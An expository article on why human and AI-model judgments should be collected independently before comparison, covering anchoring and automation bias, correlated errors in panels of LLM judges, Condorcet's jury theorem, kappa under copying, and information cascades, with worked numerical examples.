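# Keeping human and model judgments independent before they are compared

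## What it means for human and model judgments to be independent

Researchers and companies often ask people to judge the same items as an AI model, such as sentences to label, answers to rate or scans to read, and then compare or combine the two sets of judgments. How much they learn depends on whether the person and the model reached their answers separately. A judgment is independent if the judge forms it without seeing the other judge's answer, so that the two judgments share only the item and whatever the judges already had in common.

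Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared labels from the language model GPT-4 with human labels on 200 quotations from community discussions about COVID-19 vaccines. Five people marked which themes from a fixed list each quotation touched on, and a theme counted if at least three of them marked it. GPT-4 was scored against these labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered both by labels the model misses and by labels it wrongly adds. It scored 0.47 when the people had worked unaided and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from changes in the human labels.

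The suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, in which case 0.79 is nearer the truth. The score alone cannot show whether they did, because an annotator raises it as much by adopting a bad suggestion as by adopting a good one.

### Why people judge the same items as a model

Much of this work serves to score models against gold labels, the labels that researchers treat as correct. Gold labels usually come from annotators, the crowdworkers or experts who label, rate or rank items. A majority vote or a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Some teams save effort through pre-annotation, in which a machine fills in the labels and an annotator accepts or corrects them.

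Developers also use one model to grade the output of another, because human grading is slow and expensive. To check whether the grading model is reliable, they have people grade a sample of the same outputs and measure how often the human and model grades agree.

Human judgments go into training as well. Preference data are records of which of two or more model responses a judge preferred. In the notation of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, one record consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label for the annotator's choice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that people are predicted to prefer. Developers first fit a reward model to the records, which gives each response a numerical score r, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual link between scores and choices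 is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and a response with a one-point lead has a probability of about 73%. Liu and colleagues point out that a preference typically has no "true label", since different annotators may legitimately prefer different responses. So there is no answer key that could be used to check whether an annotator has submitted a model's preference instead of their own.

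In hospitals, the aim is more often to make a better joint decision. A doctor and a model assess the same scan, and one diagnosis goes into the record.

### Agreement is not the same as dependence

Two competent judges will agree much of the time even if neither knows the other exists. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, therefore distinguish causal dependence, where one opinion affects another, from probabilistic dependence, where opinions merely correlate. If one competent juror thinks the defendant guilty, a second is more likely to think so too, because both are responding to what the defendant did. A useful definition has to hold the truth fixed. Write x for the correct answer, h for the human's and m for the model's. The two judgments are independent given the truth if

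$$P(h, m \mid x) = P(h \mid x)\,P(m \mid x)$$

In words: for someone who already knows the correct answer, the model's answer carries no further information about the human's.

Suppose an annotator and a model answer yes/no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If the annotator instead copies the model on a random half of the items, the annotator is still right 80% of the time, but both are now wrong on 12% of items and they agree on 84%. A researcher who treats the annotator's labels as correct would report the model's accuracy as 68% in the first case and 84% in the second, although it is 80% in both.

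The independent figure of 68% is also wrong, because the annotator's own mistakes lower it, but the researcher can correct for them. Since the annotator is right 80% of the time, the model's accuracy p must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8. If the annotator copied on some items, the share of those items is a second unknown, and the equation no longer has a single solution.

Error correlation is the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same items in the same direction. It reduces how much information each extra judge adds. The effective number of judges expresses this loss as the number of fully independent judges who would provide as much information as the correlated ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention the extreme case, a group in which most people blindly follow one opinion leader and the majority is no wiser than that leader. Five annotators who all defer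 to the same model come close to this. Something similar can happen without a model when people answer in turn and can see earlier answers. The result is called an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which later judges follow earlier ones and their choices no longer reflect their own evidence.

### Where the dependence comes from

The most obvious source of dependence is the human seeing the model's answer before recording their own. This happens by design in an advice-first workflow. In a blind-first protocol, the human records a judgment before seeing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text discloses about its speaker, showed annotators the model's output only after their initial judgments.

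Even when a researcher hides the model's answer, the human judge may secretly consult a model. A crowdworker at home, for example, can paste the item into a chatbot and submit the reply as their own. Model influence on data presented as human judgment is called contamination. Supervised sessions can prevent it, but remote work is hard to supervise.

The human's answer can also influence the model's. This can happen if the prompt includes the annotator's label or comments along with the item or, less visibly, if the human labels were already public when the developers gathered the model's training text. Researchers are still studying whether models rely too much on a verdict in their input. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests this on language models that look for security flaws in code and receive assurances from a conventional code-checking program. One remedy it tests is to make the model commit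 to an answer before it sees the program's verdict. For a comparison with human labels, it is simpler to keep the labels out of the prompt and unpublished until the model has answered.

Human and model judgments can be dependent even when neither judge sees the other's answer, if the model's answers determine which items the human sees. In *WhoSaidIt*, after the blind first round, an expert re-examined a subset of the items centred on disagreements with the model. This caught real omissions, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that the model had correctly labelled for vegetarianism and the annotators had not. But a review of disagreements does not correct items where human and model made the same mistake. With the two 80% judges above, a perfect reviewer who sees every disagreement would correct all the errors except the shared 4%, and the model would then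 score 84% against the corrected labels. Adding a random sample of the agreed items to the review would expose these shared mistakes.

Even the order of items can reveal how a machine rated them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of candidate prints that a database search has ranked by similarity. The experimenters shuffled the list, but the supposed ranking still influenced the examiners.

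All of these have a procedural remedy, at least in principle. The remaining source of dependence, which has no such remedy, is that both judges learned from the same material. A language model's training text is largely human writing, and its annotators grew up on much the same language, concepts and stock assumptions. An item that misleads one may well mislead the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be statistically dependent even when voters do not affect one another. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other, but they still share evidence, language and methods, and these common causes usually push their errors in the same direction. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunny weather makes every juror a little more lenient.

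In their terms, if neither judge affects the other, the two judgments are independent given *all* their common causes. A blind procedure can achieve this. The arithmetic above depends on a stronger condition, independence given the truth alone, which hiding answers does not guarantee.

On the vaccine quotations, GPT-4's labels matched those of Llama, a model from a different developer, with an F1 of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against the unaided crowd. This hints that the shared part of two models' judgments may be large. Part of the gap may reflect noise in the crowd's labels, since the task was subjective and people often disagreed. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an annotator who secretly consults a different model does much less harm than one who consults the model under test.

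### Anchoring and automation bias

Even a glimpse of the other answer can influence an annotator who is free to reject it. The classic evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 from the wheel, and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

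Anchoring happens when a value seen beforehand pulls a later judgment towards it by more than the information in that value justifies. In the wheel experiment, any movement towards the number was excessive, because a random number contains no information about the United Nations. A model's label, by contrast, is often right, so a sensible person should give it some weight.

Psychologists measure that weight by recording an initial estimate I, showing advice A and recording a final judgment F:

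$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice they receive. A value of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and 1 means full adoption. If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a weight of about 0.5 would generally be rational for well-meant, independent advice, but people move only about 30% of the way on average.

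The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues shows how hard it is to say when influence becomes excessive. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated tumour cell percentages on 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a model's prediction displayed. In the final estimates, the prediction counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Rosbach and colleagues take this as confirmation of anchoring, but by the benchmark they cite, near-equal weights could also be good use of advice. The distinction hardly matters for a test of the model, because influence spoils the comparison whether or not it is justified.

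Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, is a related problem. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic hiring, quotes a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues that describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias covers errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In pre-annotation, an error of commission would be leaving a wrong label in place, and an error of omission would be failing to add a label that the model left out. Automation bias overlaps with anchoring, but someone can check carefully and still adjust too little from an anchor.

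The effect can be severe among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study was set up in a way that encouraged deference, so these rates should not be expected in a clinic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and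 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of it.

### When independence matters

The value of independence depends on what the judgments are for. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment performed better overall with the model than without it, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned an initially correct assessment for the model's wrong one. A hospital that cares only about the final estimate might reasonably accept those errors, while looking for a way to reduce them without losing the overall improvement. But the assisted estimates would be nearly useless for testing the model, because the model influenced them.

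Independence therefore matters most when the human label is there to test the model or validate an automated judge. It also matters in RLHF, because a developer who pays for human preferences may otherwise end up training on a model's preferences. It matters less when only the final decision counts, but a second opinion that repeats the first one's errors still cannot catch them, and it may do harm by reassuring people. Tversky and Kahneman observed that redundant evidence makes people more confident, even though their predictions are less accurate than they would be with independent evidence.

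Medical researchers already ask for this information when they test diagnostic AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has one checklist item on whether the people who ran or read the AI test had access to the reference results, and another on whether the people who set the reference had access to the AI's results. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedics, has a similar requirement and calls the danger of such access "review bias".

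Teams also reuse labels for new purposes. A hospital may log the diagnoses its doctors reached with a model's help, and a team may later use that log as gold labels to test the model's next version. The log can support that test only if it also includes what each doctor thought before seeing the model's output.

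## How much correlated errors cost

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote can be much more reliable than any of the voters. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, covers questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. If both conditions hold, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1.

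If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority of five such judges is right 83.7% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90.1% of the time. The gain comes from items where a few judges err and the others outvote them, which can only happen if the judges err on different items.

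Averages of numerical estimates improve in a similar way. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed a competition at a livestock show where visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 lb, and one guess in ten was below 1,074 lb or above 1,293 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected some errors in the data and found that the mean guess matched the true weight exactly. The exact match was partly luck, but the guessers erred in both directions, and most of their errors cancelled.

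### What correlation does to an average

Suppose that n judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error averages zero over many items and has variance s², the average squared size of the error. Any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average judgment is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\,n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2\,\right] = s^2\left[\,r + \frac{1-r}{n}\,\right]$$

The first term in the left-hand bracket adds up the judges' individual variances, and the second adds r·s² for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of judges. When r = 0, the variance is s²/n, which approaches zero as judges are added. When r is positive, adding judges shrinks only the (1−r)/n part, so the variance never falls below r·s².

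We can split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share, with variance r·s², and a private part, with variance (1−r)·s². Averaging shrinks the private parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

With independent judges, the variance would be s² divided by their number. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

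However large n becomes, this cannot exceed 1/r.

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Even a modest correlation between errors makes a large crowd's average much less accurate. If 800 people guess an animal's weight with a typical error of 50 lb and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is under 2 lb. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is about 22 lb, roughly what five independent guessers would achieve. These figures leave out any constant bias. If everyone tends to guess 30 lb too low on every animal, the average will be 30 lb too low.

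### Nine automated judges

Developers often have several models grade the same output and take a vote, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how different the mistakes are in a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each item, a model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The 1,000 items came from a dataset in which 100 people labeled each item, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct. The sample had equal shares of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the labelers.

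Kohli recorded a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, and calculated the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of models. The average was 0.391. The formula gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

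The raw counts show that the models tended to be wrong on the same items. Each of the nine models was right on between 64% and 72% of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been right together on about 29 items and almost never wrong together. Instead, all nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. They all chose the same label on 319 items, so 29 of those unanimous labels were wrong. A rule that sends only split votes to a person would miss all 29 errors.

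The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated independent voters with the same error patterns, their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two other sentence datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a team would need correct labels to know which model was best.

Some of the correlation could come from sentences that are hard for every judge. Kohli allowed for this by letting the simulated voters' error rates depend on how much people had disagreed about an item. That explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer division of the items. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which items are hard for models, so the true share may be larger. Some of the shared errors may also not have been errors. On 22 of the 51 items that every model got wrong, fewer than half of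 the people chose the "correct" label. Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

The obvious remedies did little. Rewording the prompt and changing the order of the labels left the result almost the same, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Mixing developers didn't help much either. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Giving more accurate models more weight in the vote recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. When the same nine models had to pick the better of two responses, as judges of preference data do, they were worth 2.0 votes. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and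 newer ones may be more or less alike.

### Sharing the truth and sharing an error

The annotator and the model in the earlier example are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 of every 100 items and are right on 64 of those, or 94%. If the annotator copies the model on half of the items, they agree on 84 of every 100 and are right on 72 of those, or only 86%.

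Agreement between two judges is therefore harmful only when they share an error. Neither can then correct the other, and their agreement looks the same as it would if both were right.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, trace shared errors among jurors to shared evidence. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty, and hears that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty", would reasonably conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Adding jurors does not add evidence, because they all learn about the crime through the same body of evidence.

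In Dietrich and List's model, each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal reading. That reading is still wrong if the evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. So the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than approaching 1 as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

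The same reasoning applies to labelling, where the item itself is the shared evidence. Suppose 10% of items are misleading, such as reviews whose sarcasm can't be detected from the text, and each judge gives the ideal reading 80% of the time. One judge is then right on 74% of items, a majority of three on about 82%, and a majority of nine on about 88%, but adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

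Kohli's nine models had no access to each other's labels, so the full correlation of 0.391 remained even though the labels were collected blind. The likely causes are overlapping training text and similar training methods, although the experiment did not test this. The models also shared a tendency to answer "contradiction" too often. They gave that answer on about half of the items that all nine got wrong, but it was correct for only 16.5% of the whole sample.

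People who share a language and culture also make correlated errors. From the 100 human labels per item, Kohli estimates that ten annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. Solving the formula for correlation gives an average of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same datasets. The comparison is biased in favor of the people, because the correct label was the most common answer from the same pool of annotators. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading became the correct answer, and a model that read the sentence properly was marked wrong.

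A team can look for judges whose errors differ. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation between judges' errors, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2, but does not settle whether mixing people and models would achieve this.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, offers some evidence that even weak judges can be useful if their errors differ from those of the others. Fifteen models estimated probabilities for questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. Douven scored the forecasts by their average squared distance from the outcome (lower is better) on 94 questions that were settled only after the models' training data ended. The simple average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A statistical method that weighted each model based on 160 earlier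 questions scored 0.241. The size of a model's weight had almost no correlation with its accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.08) and a stronger correlation with how far its errors differed from those of the others (0.48), though with only 15 models the second figure is suggestive at best. Nine of the fifteen received negative weights, meaning that the combined forecast moved away from theirs.

### What a split vote can reveal

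Measuring error correlation requires correct labels, which a team may not have. Anyone can count how often a panel disagrees, however, and the newest work on Condorcet's theorem calculates how often it should. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, begin with the ideal case, in which K independent AI advisers are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. They treat a panel as visibly split if there are at least two advisers on each side. For four or more advisers, the probability of a split is

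$$P_{\text{split}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp + q) - p^{K-1}(Kq + p)$$

The first subtracted term is the probability that at most one adviser is right, and the second is the probability that at most one is wrong.

As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split on 61% of questions. For a large panel of K advisers, each with accuracy p and error rate q, the probability of avoiding a split shrinks roughly like p^K, and the probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K. These rates are equal when p = 4q, or 80% accuracy. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel is split more often than its majority is right. At 70% accuracy this first happens with 14 advisers, who are split 95% of the time and have a correct majority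 94% of the time. Most of those split panels still have a correct majority, so a user who treats a split as a sign of failure will often reject a correct answer.

If a panel splits less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, its members probably share errors. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers whose answers depended partly on a common random factor. At the stronger of two settings, the panel split on 63% of items, compared with 95% for independent advisers. All 14 were wrong together on about one item in 66, whereas this would have happened on one in twenty million if their errors had been independent.

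The test is imperfect because it needs an estimate of the advisers' accuracy, and because a panel also splits less often when many items are easy or the advisers differ in skill. Sasahara and colleagues also construct a panel of four whose errors are positively correlated but which splits on 40% of items, compared with 26% for an independent panel.

Another of their examples shows that a majority vote can be more accurate when judges' errors are correlated than when they are independent. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, with all three right on half of the items, exactly two right on 30% and none right on 20%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.52, so by the formula they are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. But their majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three independent judges of the same individual accuracy. Their majority does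 better because it is wrong only when all three judges are wrong, so no correct vote is outvoted.

The same correlation can also occur with a less accurate majority. Suppose the three judges give one common answer on 52% of items and answer independently on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time and the correlation is still 0.52, but the majority is right only 74% of the time. The effective number describes the variance of an average exactly, but it is only an approximate guide to the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how the errors are distributed across items.

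### When an annotator copies the displayed label

A simple model shows how far copying inflates agreement. Suppose that a human and a model who work separately agree on a share a of the items. The annotator now sees the model's label before answering, adopts it outright with probability c, and otherwise judges as before. The observed agreement is

$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

If blind agreement is 0.6 and the annotator adopts 40% of the displayed labels, observed agreement is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76.

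Researchers usually correct agreement for chance before they report it. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of doctors who decide at random whether a past operation was appropriate. Two such doctors agree on 50% of cases if they use both answers equally often, and on 68% if they each answer "appropriate" 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The statistician and psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the standard correction, kappa, in 1960:

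$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 0 when raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If there are two labels and each rater uses them equally often, pₑ is 0.5. With the same model labels in both comparisons, the blind one then gives a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.20, and the one with copying gives (0.76 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.52.

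Kappa does not correct for copying because its chance term, pₑ, depends only on how often the raters use each label. An annotator who copies the model's answers on a random share c of items still uses both labels equally often, so pₑ stays at 0.5 and the copied labels count as real agreement. Whenever copying leaves pₑ unchanged, it changes kappa from κ to c + (1 − c)κ. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reports a common rule of thumb that treats values below 0.40 as poor and values from 0.40 to 0.75 as fair to good, but notes that the scale is arbitrary. By that rule, letting the annotator see a model's answers can move the model's kappa from the poor range to the fair-to-good range.

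Cohen's method was not meant for such data. Banerjee and colleagues describe a set-up in which two raters sort the same subjects into categories and "operate independently". The raters must work independently, but their labels may still correlate.

A team that has some blind labels can estimate the copying rate c by comparing how often annotators agree with the model when they see its label and when they don't. In the example, c = (0.76 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.4. This estimate is rough because real annotators are probably more likely to copy a plausible label than an odd one, and because seeing a label may influence their judgment even when they don't copy it.

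Adding annotators does not solve the problem if they all see the same model label. Suppose each annotator copies that label with probability c, and that annotators and model err equally often and, apart from the copying, independently. Two annotators share a copied error only when both copy, so the correlation between their errors is c². If c = 0.4, the correlation is 0.16, so five annotators are worth about three independent ones, and adding more can never make the group worth more than 6.25.

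A majority vote among annotators can fail more abruptly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classical model of voting in which each voter copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability. Here, the leader is the AI model. When its label is wrong, an annotator gets the item right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − c)p. For annotators who are right 80% of the time alone and copy 40% of the time, that is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Because this is below one half, a large crowd will usually endorse the model's mistake, and will do so more reliably as it grows. If the annotators copy only 30% of the time, the probability is 0.56, and a large crowd will usually overrule the model.

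The tipping point is c = 1 − 1/(2p), or 37.5% for these annotators. It is lower on harder items, dropping to 17% on those that annotators get right only 60% of the time when working alone. Annotators may well copy most on hard items, so the crowd could miss the model's errors there even if the average copying rate is below 37.5%.

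## How seeing earlier judgments makes a group follow them

The last calculation assumed a rate at which annotators copy. Two economics papers from 1992 explain why people copy, even when they are careful and only want the right answer.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private hint, equally reliable for everyone, and can see where earlier people went but not what their hints were. Suppose 99 of the hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out the first person's hint, which cancels out their own, so they fall back on the 51% and go to A as well. They would have gone there whatever their hint, so the third person learns nothing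 from their choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 end up at A, although the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a more general analysis of such cascades, in which people's choices stop reflecting their own evidence. Under mild assumptions, the probability that a cascade starts approaches 1 as the number of people choosing in turn grows.

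### A cascade step by step

In a simple example, people take turns answering the same yes/no question, where both answers are equally likely to be correct at the outset. Each person has a private signal, such as their own reading of a text, that is right two times in three, and the signals err independently. Everyone hears the earlier answers but not the signals behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own signal.

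1. The first person answers according to their own signal.
2. The second person can infer the first signal from the first answer. If the two signals agree, the second person gives the same answer. If they conflict, the evidence is balanced and the second person goes with their own signal. Either way, the second answer reveals the second signal.
3. If the first two answers agree, the third person knows of two signals on one side. Even a contrary signal of their own leaves the count at two to one, so they follow the first two. So does everyone after them.
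4. If the first two answers differ, they cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they differ, and the process starts again with the next two people. One cascade in five is therefore wrong, however many people follow. Cascades also start early, since the probability that ten people judge in turn without starting one is (4/9)⁵, or about 1.7%.

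The result depends on how people settle ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin, so two matching answers may reflect only one signal. By their formula, the share of wrong cascades then rises to 29%.

Copying makes people late in the line more accurate, since they are right 80% of the time and would be right only 67% of the time alone, but it makes the group's majority less accurate. If nine people with these signals answered separately, their majority would be right 86% of the time. With 101 people it would be right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with only 80% when they answer in turn. Banerjee calls this loss a "herd externality", in which a person who joins the crowd deprives everyone further back of useful evidence.

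The order of the judges also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the most accurate person goes first, the second person copies them, and the whole group is only as accurate as its first member. If the first person is slightly less accurate than the others, the second relies on their own signal, which gives later people more information. Having the least accurate judge go first can therefore help. Many military courts follow a similar rule, with the most junior officer voting first.

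Both papers also find that a group may do better if its early members cannot see one another's choices. In Banerjee's model, people who do not yet know when their turn to choose will come might all agree to a rule that hides the early choices in this way.

A cascade depends on the signals of the few people who started it, so a little new evidence can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. If the group also receives an average of ten public signals, each no more reliable than a private one, the probability rises to 0.98.

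### Why a rational annotator copies a better model

The same reasoning applies to labelling. In an invented example, five annotators decide whether comments are abusive, and half of the comments are. Each annotator working alone is right 75% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The annotators know these figures and want to be right.

An annotator reads a comment as harmless but sees that the model has labelled it abusive. The model's label favours "abusive" by 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.7 to 1. The annotator's own reading favours "harmless" by 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. The combined odds are 5.7/3, or about 1.9 to 1 in favour of "abusive", a probability of 65%, so the sensible choice is to submit the model's label. The annotator would also submit the model's label if the two agreed, so the annotator's own reading doesn't affect the result.

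All five annotators reason in the same way, so their five votes carry the information of one. Their majority is right 85% of the time, but it would have been right 90% of the time if they had worked blind. The model would score 100% against these labels and 78% against the blind ones. The 78% is below the model's true accuracy of 85% because the blind majority is sometimes wrong.

A less accurate model can start a cascade if annotators also see one another's labels. Suppose the model is right only 70% of the time, and the first annotator rightly trusts their own reading over the model's. If that reading agrees with the model's, the second annotator sees two matching labels, which together outweigh a contrary reading of their own. The second annotator and everyone after them then copy that label.

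Real annotators are more certain about some items than others. In the original example, someone who is 95% sure that a comment is harmless has odds of 19 to 1 and should overrule the model. Annotators should copy the model on every item only if their confidence in their own reading always stays below the model's known accuracy. Those who overestimate the model will copy more than they should, and those who distrust it will copy less.

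### Tests with sequential answers

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the theory with signals of the same strength as in the worked example. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b". The experimenters picked an urn at random, and participants took turns drawing a ball privately and announcing which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses could have started one.

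However, people may follow others without doing the calculation. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether cascades come from rational updating and found little support for it. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. If annotators behave like those participants, they will copy less than the invented example predicts.

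How people are paid also affects whether they follow earlier judgments. When experimenters repeated the urn task but rewarded people for the majority being correct instead of their own guess, cascades became much rarer. When they gave larger rewards for matching the majority than for being right, cascades were common. Labelling projects that pay or rate annotators by their agreement with others create a similar incentive to follow the majority.

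In the urn experiments, participants are told exactly how reliable their signals are. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, used questions that people could answer from knowledge or by eye, such as which of two shapes is larger or which of two paintings is a Van Gogh. According to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two options each. In one condition, people answered in turn and saw how many earlier participants had chosen each option, while in the other they did not see earlier choices.

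On 25 of the questions, most people answering alone were right. On those questions, the groups that saw the running tally reached a correct majority 160 times out of 200 across eight sessions, while the independent groups did so 179 times, according to figures in Frey and van de Rijt's appendix. The independent groups did better in seven sessions and tied in the eighth. Yet seeing the tally made individual votes more accurate, as the cascade model predicts.

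A second experiment, run online, included groups of 100. Early mistakes eventually disappeared on easy questions, but wrong majorities on hard questions showed no tendency to correct themselves. The second fifty people in these groups also followed the tally more closely than the first fifty did.

Frey and van de Rijt's mathematical model suggests why difficulty matters. If 20% of people would get a question wrong when answering alone, the only stable outcome is a large correct majority, even under strong influence. If 40% would get it wrong, moderate influence creates two stable outcomes, one in which almost everyone is right and one in which only 19% are. Which one a group reaches depends on its first few votes.

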